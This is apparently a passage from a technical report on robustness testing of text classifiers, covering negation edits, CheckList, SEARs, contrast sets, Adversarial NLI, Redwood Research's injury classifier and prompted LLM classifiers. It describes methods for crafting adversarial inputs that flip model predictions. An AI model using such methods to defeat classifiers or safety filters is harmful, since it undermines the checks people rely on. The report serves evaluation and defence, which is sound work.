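A wrong answer after an irrelevant negation or a negated rewording counts as an oversensitivity error, and a wrong answer after a reversal counts as an overstability error. The tester divides each count by the number of edits of that kind whose originals the classifier labelled correctly. The rates should stay separate because averaging over the three edits would rank the useless classifier in the last column best, with two right answers out of three.

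The scores record a classifier's predictions but not the reasons for them. The classifier that ignores "not" treats the rewording as "did lose my attention", so it changes its prediction. This counts as oversensitivity, even though the change comes from ignoring a word.

### Deciding which rewordings to admit

Few negated phrases mean exactly the same as a positive one, so rewordings need the most care. "The joke failed to amuse me" and "The joke did not succeed in amusing me" are close enough. But "The airline failed to apologise" does not mean "The airline did not succeed in apologising", which suggests that it tried. The tester therefore has to judge whole sentences, not pairs of words. A workable rule is:

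1. If each sentence follows from the other, admit the pair. The prediction should stay the same in any task where the label depends only on meaning.
2. If not, have five judges label the edited text, as in Adversarial GLUE. If at least four choose the original label, admit the pair for this task only. A changed prediction is then a mistake, but not proof of oversensitivity.
3. If at least four choose the same new label, move the pair to the reversals.
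4. Discard everything else.

For the first step, *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) gives three ways to check whether sentence B follows from sentence A. If it does, nobody can sensibly assert A and deny B, or assert A and express doubt about B, and adding "In fact, B" after A sounds redundant.

"Good" and "not bad" fail this check in one direction. "Not bad" follows from "good", because "The film is good, but it is bad" is a contradiction. But "good" doesn't follow from "not bad", because "The film is not bad, but it isn't good either" makes sense. The pair then goes to the five judges, who will probably call "The film is not bad" positive if they have only two labels to choose from. If the classifier predicts star ratings, the judges may well give that sentence fewer stars than "The film is good".

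Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured how far negation moves sentiment. They showed people four words or phrases at a time and asked for the most positive and the most negative. A phrase's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so it lies between −1 and 1. Negating a positive word lowered its score by 0.93 on average, and negating a negative word raised its score by 0.79. The averages hide large differences between words:

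| Word | Score | With "never" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.56 | −0.54 |
| easy | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| better | 0.49 | 0.67 |

"Never good" is almost an exact reversal, "never easy" is only mildly negative, and "never better" is higher praise than "better". A tester therefore can't assume that putting "never" in front of a positive word reverses the label. The researchers estimated that people reliably notice a difference in sentiment of about 0.07 or more. If a classifier returns a graded score, the tester could reject any rewording that moves the human score by more than that. Phrases with nearly equal scores can still differ in meaning, so this check doesn't replace the others.

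Double negatives carry a tone. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) notes that "not not x" doesn't always mean x, and gives "Not bad!" as an example of litotes, an understatement made with a negative. "Not bad!" can be warm praise, while "I don't dislike this film" sounds grudging. Judges need to see the surrounding text to tell whether a double negative is warm or grudging.

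The scope of a negation, the part of the sentence it applies to, can also be ambiguous. "The film is not good because of its cast" may mean that the cast spoils the film, or that the film is good for some other reason. The two readings have opposite labels, so the tester should reword the sentence or drop it.

A negated sentence may also imply something that a positive rewording leaves out. "The film did not open in March" suggests that it opened in some other month. In *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations* (2022), annotators found a positive implication for 67.1% of 4,472 negated verbs.

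Edits meant to reverse the label also need human labels. For *FLUKE*, a set of robustness tests, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) added various kinds of negation to movie review sentences and had people relabel them. The correct label changed for only 53% of the sentences. Some edits were double negatives or weak negations such as "seldom", which need not reverse the label. Still, a tester who expected every negation to change the label would have marked many correct predictions as errors.

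### An always-true clause in entailment tests

The best-known test of irrelevant negation is by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. In this task, a model is given a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Naik and colleagues sampled the errors of a strong model and found that in 13% of them, a word such as "no" or "not" seemed to have pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". To test this, they took the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, a collection drawn from many kinds of writing, and added "and false is not true" to the end of the second sentence of each pair. The added statement is always true, so joining it on with "and" doesn't change when the sentence is true, and the correct label stays the same.

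They also ran a version with "and true is true", which contains no negation. The table gives results for six models, all designed in 2017 or earlier. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Added to the second sentence | Average accuracy of the six models | Accuracy of the best model on unedited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| "and true is true" | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| "and false is not true" | 47.2% | 39.5% |

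Negation accounted for the smaller part of the drop in accuracy. The clause without "not" lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and the clause with "not" lowered it by another 6. The models answered "neutral" more often than before, not "contradiction" as the researchers had expected. Naik and colleagues conclude that the added words lower accuracy mainly by making the two sentences look less alike. People coped with the strange clauses. When "and true is true" was added, their labels matched the recorded ones 91% of the time.

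A tester who adds an irrelevant negation should therefore also run the test with a matching clause that has no negation, such as "I saw it in 2D" for the film review. Only the difference between the two results is evidence about negation.

The researchers then retrained two of the models on the original pairs plus a copy of each with "and false is not true" added. A simple recurrent network improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on the edited test pairs, nearly its accuracy on unedited ones. When they replaced the clause with "green is not red", its accuracy was only 49.0%. It had learned to ignore one particular clause, so a developer who retrains on one added clause has to test with others. The other model, the most accurate of the six before retraining, reached only about 49% with either clause and dropped from 74.2% to 66.6% on unedited pairs.

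### CheckList's negation tests

In their 2020 CheckList paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on movie reviews. They filled templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with words from lists, producing many short sentences whose labels were obvious. The table shows how often each model failed. The results for the services date from November 2019.

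| Example | Expected label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | Positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | Negative | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
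| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | Negative | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| This aircraft is not private. | Neutral | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

A negated criticism is weaker than praise, so it is sensible to accept either "positive" or "neutral" for "not poor". The commercial services did much worse when the negation was far from the word it applied to. RoBERTa handled negation at the end of the sentence but failed on more than half of the questions answered with "No".

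The last row covers a kind of irrelevant negation, since whether an aircraft is private has no bearing on sentiment. The high failure rates for BERT and RoBERTa in that row are partly unfair because their training data had only positive and negative labels. The researchers therefore counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The commercial services offered a neutral label and still failed on 40% to 74% of these sentences.

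Ordinary test data would not have revealed these faults. BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9% accurate on the movie review sentences that contained negation.

Most of these sentences are not edits of an original, so the failure rates don't measure how often an edit turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. A model that fails on "The food is not poor" may also have been wrong about "The food is poor". A tester can measure this by running both versions and scoring only the pairs where the model got the version without the negation right.

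CheckList also tested models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. RoBERTa never labeled "How can I become a biased person?" and its counterpart with "not biased" as duplicates, so its failure rate on reversals was 0%. But it failed 88.6% of the time on rewordings that asked how to become "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which the researchers count as duplicates. A model that answers "not duplicate" whenever only one question contains "not" would produce the same pattern. The expected answer for the second pair is debatable because someone can be neither positive nor negative. The pair therefore fails the test of mutual entailment, and some of RoBERTa's "failures" may be reasonable answers.

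### Training against one error can worsen the other

Developers often respond to oversensitivity by training the classifier on texts with synonyms swapped in, so that it gives the same answer. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether this makes a model more likely to keep its answer even when the meaning changes. They attacked entailment models with synonyms and antonyms. The synonym attack looks for swaps that change the prediction. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same even though the correct label should change. In one example, BERT was 99.3% confident that a sentence about "employers" followed from another, and 99.5% confident after "employers" was changed to "employee".

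The researchers trained models on MultiNLI using several methods. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training. A2T trains on texts altered by the attack of the same name. Balanced training is the researchers' own method.

| Model and training | Accuracy on unedited pairs | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
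| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER cut the success rate of the synonym attack by about two thirds but raised that of the antonym attack by 6 percentage points on BERT and 11 on RoBERTa. Accuracy on unedited pairs barely changed for BERT, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the synonym attack would have thought SAFER had worked.

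Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between distance and meaning. In the model's representation, a synonym may lie further from the original word than an antonym does, so training the model to ignore every change within a certain distance also trains it to ignore some changes that matter. SAFER's choice of synonyms may have contributed, because it took them from the nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings. If any of those neighbours were antonyms, the training directly taught the model to ignore them.

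Balanced training uses both kinds of edit. In its simpler version, it adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

α · d(x, x_syn) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_ant)),

where x is the original, x_syn a version with synonyms, x_ant a version with an antonym, and d the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation. The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original, and α and β set the weight of each. The table shows a variant that compares all three texts at once.

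Balanced training greatly reduced the success of the antonym attack, but the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as after SAFER. It therefore improves the trade-off between resisting the two attacks but does not remove it. The trade-off is not inevitable, however, since A2T gave some protection against synonyms and left the antonym results almost unchanged.

The antonym figures are probably somewhat too high for every method, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct label. In one of the paper's examples, changing the weather from "great" to "bad" doesn't affect the label, which depends on another part of the sentence. The experiments also used antonyms rather than the word "not". A developer who trains a classifier to ignore irrelevant negations runs a similar risk, and should rerun the reversals after each such repair.

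### Negation in models from 2025 and 2026

Large language models handle many edits better than BERT does, but negation still causes them trouble. Otmakhova and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write about 100 negated texts for each task, and people checked that the edits were fluent and assigned new labels. The researchers then measured how often a model's answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

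U = 100 × (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

where oᵢ is 1 if the model is right about original i and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the same for the edited text. The formula compares correctness instead of predictions, so it works whether or not the correct label changes.

In the table, "contradiction" means deciding whether the last line of a conversation contradicts what came before, and "pronouns" means deciding whom a pronoun refers to.

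| Model | Sentiment, negation | Contradiction, negation | Pronouns, negation | Sentiment, average of 17 kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 22.9% | 29.0% | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 31.0% | 21.4% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.7% | 25.0% | 30.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 22.4% | 3.6% |

When GPT-5 classified sentiment, no misspelling changed whether it was right, and replacing words with synonyms or related words did so in only 1% of cases. Adding a negation changed whether GPT-5 was right in 16 of 96 sentences, compared with 22 for BERT. That gap is too small to show that GPT-5 handles negation better. Warning GPT-5 in the prompt that the text contained a negation did not change its score.

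Some of these errors may be disagreements about the label. The annotators' agreement on the negated reviews was 84%. They were told to label "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" negative, even though the instructions described its sentiment as vague. A film can fall short of "ultimate" and still be good, so "positive" might be a defensible answer for a sentence like this. The score also combines edits that reverse the label with edits that don't, so it can't show whether GPT-5 tends to ignore negations or overreact to them.

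Newer models ignore some negations when answering questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, for example "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any answer other than Madrid would count as a change. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave its original answer 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. Among six open models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

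This is overstability, but the figures don't carry over directly to classifiers. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. "The film is not good" is an ordinary sentence that gives no reason to treat the "not" as a mistake. The link with confidence is still a reason to include reviews that the classifier labels with near certainty when testing reversals.

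Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined open models including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found components that process negation correctly. Later parts of the network rely on simple shortcuts and override these components. Switching those later parts off greatly improved accuracy on negated questions.

Larger models are not reliably better either. When Otmakhova and colleagues negated parts of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 had an instability score of 22% with 8 billion parameters, 17% with 70 billion and 18% with 405 billion.

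The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether it was negated with a prefix, such as "un-", or with the word "not". A classifier that passes with "not happy" may therefore still fail with "unhappy". Yoon and colleagues used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" for each question, and a test set for a classifier should include the same variety, plus prefixes.

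## Comparing automatic attacks with examples written by people

In most of the tests so far, a program proposes the edits and people only check them. People can also write the edits themselves. They are slower than a program, but they understand the text and can change it in ways that a paraphraser or a list of synonyms doesn't offer.

### Rewording one text at a time

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their method with people on visual questions and movie review sentences. For each task, they took 100 inputs that the model had handled correctly and showed each one to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker had ten attempts to reword the input so that the prediction changed but the meaning did not, and saw the new prediction after each attempt. The workers then picked the successful rewording closest in meaning to the original.

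The researchers compared these rewordings with the program's highest-scoring adversary for the same input. In a third condition, workers chose the one closest in meaning to the input from the program's top five adversaries. At least ten other workers rated each result from 1 (completely unrelated to the original) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). A result counted as a success if its median rating was at least 4. There were three workers per input, for a total of 300 comparisons per task.

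| Source of the paraphrase | Success on visual questions | Success on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 25% |
| Program's top adversary | 36% | 26% |
| Program's top five, with a person choosing | 45% | 33% |
| People or the program's top adversary, whichever worked | 52% | 41% |

People and the program did about equally well. The program's figures come from only 100 inputs per task, so they have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Nie reports 18% for the program and 16% for people on visual questions, but those figures count only the comparisons in which one succeeded and the other failed. Letting a person choose from the program's top five paraphrases helped on both tasks. The program's scorer often ranks a bad paraphrase first, but a good one is often close behind, and people recognise it easily.

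In about a third of the comparisons, either people or the program succeeded, but not both, which is why using both raises the success rate so much.

People also made much larger edits than the program. On sentiment, people's edits differed from the original by 43.3 characters on average, and the program's by 9.0. On visual questions, the averages were 18.1 for people and 6.2 for the program. For example, the program turned "Today the graphics are crap" into "Today, graphics are bullshit", while one person changed "this movie was a huge disappointment" to "this movie did not deliver what I hoped".

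People could also use the picture. One person changed "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", which asks the same thing only if all the suitcases are on the shelf. The program's only input is the question, so it can't check whether that edit is safe. But people missed small changes such as "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?". A person with only ten attempts probably won't spend many on near-copies, while the program can easily try dozens.

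### Writing rules

The 26 people with graduate training who vetted the SEARs first wrote rules of their own. Their task was to cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning of the texts, and to submit their best set of at most ten rules. An interface let them edit validation texts, see the new predictions and create search-and-replace rules. For each rule, it showed how many mistakes the rule caused and which texts it changed.

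| | Visual questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by the rules people wrote | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the SEARs they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent checking 20 SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The SEARs flipped three to five times as many predictions as the rules people wrote, and took people less time. Adding people's rules to the accepted SEARs still raised the share of flipped predictions by about 1.5 percentage points on each task, so the accepted SEARs had missed roughly half of the predictions that people's rules flipped.

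The comparison favours the program. The researchers told people they could finish each task in about 15 minutes, which is little time to learn an unfamiliar model's weak spots. The times for SEARs cover only checking the rules, not computing them.

The program selected its rules on the same data researchers used to score them. People also saw flip counts as they worked, but the program compared far more rules, so it had more chances to find some that did well by luck. According to Nie, people's feedback covered only 100 examples. If so, a rule that flips 1% of predictions would have caused about one visible mistake, so people would have struggled to tell good rules from useless ones.

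Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On visual questions, the single rule *What NOUN → Which NOUN* flipped 3.9% of correct predictions, more than people's whole sets of rules did on average. The clear cause was that the training data contained no questions beginning with "Which". On sentiment, the rule *is → was* flipped 4%, but it changes the tense. Without it, the accepted SEARs would still flip at least 6.9%, about twice as many as people's rules.

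Other participants might have written better rules. Only half of the participants tried part-of-speech tags in their rules for visual questions, and only 36% did for sentiment, although such tags let one rule cover many texts. Nie remarks that the experts should have been linguistics students. The study is good evidence that people get better results from spending 15 minutes checking proposed rules than writing their own, but the size of the advantage may differ for people with more time or other training.

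### Swapping words under an algorithm's limits

In the 2018 study, people could reword a sentence however they liked. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave people the same restricted task as a word-substitution attack. Forty-three crowd workers edited 170 IMDB reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.8% accurate. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and they were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. The interface highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction and showed the new prediction after every change. Workers had to submit at least 15 changes per review before moving on.

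The researchers ran four algorithms on the same reviews. TextFooler, BAE and a genetic search appeared earlier in this report. The fourth, SememePSO, looks for replacements that share basic units of meaning with the original word. Other workers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of all the edited reviews.

| Source of the edits | Reviews that fooled the classifier | Of these, kept the original sentiment | Queries per valid success |
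|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough rate of valid successes. People had the lowest rate, at 28%, compared with 33% to 35% for the genetic search and BAE and 82% or more for the other two algorithms. Among the successful edits that kept the sentiment, people's were not significantly more or less natural than any algorithm's.

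People's examples probably had low validity because the interface immediately showed them the classifier's prediction but not whether readers would still see the same sentiment. They also found the rules hard to follow. When the same workers could swap words without preserving meaning or grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. Researchers with experience in language processing had a lower success rate under the full rules than the crowd workers, possibly because they followed the rules more strictly.

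One negative review contained the phrase "one of the dullest movies". A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes", while TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Both versions fooled the classifier. Readers still rated both as clearly negative, although neither "simplest" nor "neatest" is a synonym for "dullest".

Mozes and colleagues emphasise that people needed far fewer queries, but their count leaves out the queries used to highlight important words. Highlighting takes about one query per word, so a 200-word review needs about 200, not far below BAE's total. People were also slow, taking 111 minutes on average for four reviews, although the times varied widely, so some workers may have taken breaks. Using fewer queries would matter mainly against a service that limits or charges for queries, and only if the tester could do without the highlighting.

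### Adding a distracting sentence

The 2017 attack by Jia and Liang on reading comprehension models combines rules with human editing. A program starts with a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" It replaces names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. It then combines the altered question with a fake answer to form a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five workers each correct the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer. The attack tries each remaining version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer.

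The correct answer stays the same because the added sentence is about something else. Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Across 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When they instead added a randomly chosen approved sentence, without querying the model, the average fell to about 47. Roughly three quarters of the drop therefore didn't depend on choosing the worst sentence for each model.

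People coped much better than the models. Their F1 score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when a random sentence was added and to 79.5 when the worst one was added. The 79.5 is partly an artefact, because the attack picks the worst of up to five attempts and so captures occasional mistakes that people would make anyway. When people gave a wrong answer only after a sentence was added, the answer came from that sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models.

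Jia and Liang call this fault overstability, even though the prediction changes and the correct answer does not. They use the term because the models answer as if the statement about NBC still matched the question about ABC, despite the changes that made it irrelevant. A similar test for a sentiment classifier might add praise for a different film to a negative review.

In this attack, rules determined what each sentence would say, and the workers mainly made it readable and checked that it was safe to add. A variant without people searched for any ten words that would confuse the model, and reduced the average F1 score of four models to 6.7. It did more damage, but its output was gibberish, so it provides less evidence about text that someone might write.

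### Contrast sets

Unlike paraphrase attacks, the small edits in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets typically change the correct label. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, changed the test examples without consulting a model while editing, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks.

A BERT classifier was 93.8% accurate on the original IMDB test set and 84.2% accurate on 488 edited reviews. It labelled both the original and the edited version correctly in 77.8% of pairs. If its accuracy on the originals in these pairs was also 93.8%, it mislabelled the edited version of about 17% of the reviews it had first labelled correctly. Because there are only two labels, it must have kept its old prediction for these reviews after the correct label had changed.

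Researchers who had not written the edits labelled 94.3% of a sample of original reviews correctly and 93.9% of the edited versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to read. In a task of judging whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 85.7%, while people's fell from 91.5% to 90.3%.

Writing an edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, so 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues consider this a good use of experts because a program usually has to be able to do the task already before it can change a label on purpose. They suggest leaving easier edits, such as paraphrases and word replacements, to automatic methods. The two SEARs studies support this division of labour.

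### Writing new examples against a live model

People can also write new examples from scratch, trying until the model makes a mistake. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and a label (entailment, contradiction or neutral), and asked for a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each try and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each apparent error, and a third broke ties.

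In one example, a passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral". No synonym list or paraphraser would produce this statement, because the worker had to infer it from the story.

The researchers repeated the process for three rounds, each against a model trained on more data, including the examples from earlier rounds.

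| Round | Model | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

The third round used more varied passages, which may explain why errors became slightly more common again. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell to 6.9%. Across all three rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors.

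The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so a low score on them doesn't mean a model is usually wrong. The BERT model from the first round scored 0% on that round's test set by design. A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, compared with about 33% for guessing.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research used a live model to look for much rarer faults. They trained a classifier to detect whether the next sentence of a story introduced a physical injury, and contractors tried to write injuries that it would miss. Contractors could submit an example if they believed that somebody was hurt and the classifier's injury score was below 0.05.

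The researchers then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The tool saved a lot of time, both before and after the researchers retrained the classifier on earlier attacks.

| Classifier | Minutes per example without the tool | Minutes per example with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | 13 |
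| After retraining | 44 | 26 |

The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The examples also became less clear-cut. One that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while one that fooled the retrained classifier only implied that somebody's father had died. Ziegler and colleagues could still find examples with more direct injuries when they used the tool themselves, because some of them searched in different ways. A slow search by one group of writers is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain.

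When contractors wrote examples for the training set without the tool, labellers judged only 46% of them to be injurious. Results were similar for people's word substitutions, 58% of which kept the sentiment, and for Adversarial NLI, where checkers confirmed about half of the apparent errors. People who are trying to fool a model often write something that others label differently from the writer, so testers should have human-written examples checked as strictly as automatic ones.

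### Language models as writers

The programs compared with people in 2018 and 2021 mostly replaced words or short phrases. A current language model can also restructure sentences and, if it accepts images, use a picture. People's ability to make longer and freer edits therefore probably gives them less of an advantage than it did then.

Ziegler and colleagues provide an early example of a language model working from human examples. They had GPT-3 paraphrase hand-written snippets and kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted as safe. This produced 12,514 training examples from 1,492 hand-written ones. But labellers judged only 21% of the paraphrases injurious, less than half the share among the originals. Some paraphrases had probably lost the injury, and the selection would have favoured these because the classifier was right to accept them.

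*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Three language models rewrote people's statements to fool a classifier meant to tell truths from lies. Each new prompt included the model's earlier attempts and the classifier's feedback, similar to what crowd workers received in the older studies. Nobody edited or selected the models' output before human raters judged it.

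That setup lets researchers compare writers who have similar information, but deception is an unusual classification task. Raters can judge whether a rewrite still makes the same claims, but they can't establish the correct label just by reading it, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what its author knew. For sentiment or topic, raters can check both, so a developer would learn more by repeating the comparison on their own task.

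### Choosing a source of examples

The accuracy drops in these studies can't be used to rank the methods, because some of the edits keep the correct label and others change it. The studies also selected examples differently. Jia and Liang's main attack kept the sentence that harmed each model most, people wrote contrast sets without regard to the models' answers, and the Adversarial NLI test sets kept only examples that a model got wrong.

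| Source of examples | Correct label | Human effort | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEARs, checked by people | Kept | 16 to 30 seconds per rule | Finding wording faults that affect many texts |
| Free rewording by people | Kept, if judges agree | Up to ten attempts per text, plus at least ten judges | Testing changes of structure and use of context |
| Word substitution by people | Kept in 58% of successful edits | About 28 minutes per review | Testing with few queries; otherwise an algorithm is better |
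| Distracting sentences | Kept | Five editors and three checkers per generated sentence | Testing whether irrelevant text misleads the model |
| Contrast sets | Usually changed | 1 to 3 minutes of an expert's time per edit | Finding overstability and comparing models |
| New examples against a live model | Chosen by the writer | About 5 minutes in Adversarial NLI, 13 to 44 for injuries, plus checkers | Finding faults that nobody thought to test |

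For paraphrase tests, a developer with little time should have a program or language model propose several edits and let people choose among them. The time saved is better used to write contrast sets, which can be reused when the classifier changes. Examples written against a live model lose some of their value after retraining, because the new model may have different faults and people have to attack it again to find them.

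## Testing a large language model used as a classifier

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models trained for one task. Many developers now skip that training and instead prompt a large language model with an instruction, such as to choose "positive" or "negative", followed by the text to label. A tester can attack this prompted classifier with the same rewordings, but a changed answer is harder to interpret.

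### What changes with a prompted classifier

A trained classifier can return only its own labels, but a language model may answer with a word that isn't one of the labels it was given. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, give the example of a model that has to choose from sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise but answers "happy". If an edit to the input changes the model's answer from "joy" to "happy", a program that compares the two words will record a changed prediction, although the model still recognises the same emotion. Testers should decide in advance which other words to accept for each label, and count any answer that is neither a label nor an accepted word as invalid, separately from wrong labels.

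The same query can also produce different labels. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it should always write the most probable next word, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models sorted survey answers into categories twice, both times at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. Only Mistral's labels were identical both times, though GPT's and Llama's were close. A very high temperature can ruin the output. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking had a median accuracy of 82.6% at temperature 1 and 0% at 1.5, its maximum. Guessing would normally score above 0%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable labels.

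Attacks such as TextFooler need confidence scores, which may be unavailable. A tester can ask the model to state its confidence, but the request changes some labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), adding this request to the instruction raised the share of tweets that models labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. The stated confidence also corresponded more closely to how often a model repeated its own label than to how often it agreed with people.

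Repeating a query gives a rough estimate of the model's confidence in a label. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model classified each text five times at temperature 0.7. If all five answers agree, the model's confidence is probably high, and if they differ, the text is probably close to the boundary between two labels.

Finally, the developer could have worded the instruction differently. If rewording it changes the labels, the measured accuracy depends partly on an arbitrary choice of words. Sensitivity to the wording of the input, which users write, means instead that some users will get worse results than others.

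### How often identical queries give different labels

Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not, three times under each of 12 task designs. They measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The median was 0.91, but kappa was as low as 0.19 for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Other studies found either less variation or more. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), two rounds of labelling by the same Llama model agreed almost perfectly. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports much lower agreement for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the harder task of naming the distorted patterns of thinking in a text.

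Kappa is hard to compare with a flip rate, so the last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the share of texts on which two runs would disagree. The estimate is (1 − kappa) / 2, which assumes a task with two equally common labels.

| Model and task | Runs | Kappa or similar measure | Disagreement between two runs, if two labels were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, empathy | 2 | 0.99 | 0.5% |
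| Seven models, offensive and hateful tweets (median) | 3 | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same tweets | 3 | 0.19 to 0.80 | 10% to 41% |
| GPT-4 at temperature 0.5, distorted thinking | 5 | 0.78 | 11% |
| GPT-4o at temperature 0.7, distorted thinking | 5 | 0.52 | 24% |

A single SEAR typically flipped 1% to 4% of predictions on the older models. With a prompted classifier, noise alone could produce that many changes. Noise also varies so much between models and tasks that a tester can't take a baseline from another study.

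### Separating noise, input and instruction

The tester first fixes the model version, temperature and list of accepted answers, and sends one text per query. Sending several at once saves money, but Reiter and colleagues found that putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points. The test then has three parts:

1. Run the unedited texts with the original instruction at least twice. The share of labels that change is the baseline.
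2. Reword only the texts, keep the original instruction, and check that the rewordings are valid.
3. Reword only the instruction and keep the unedited texts. Use several instructions that people judge to be equivalent.

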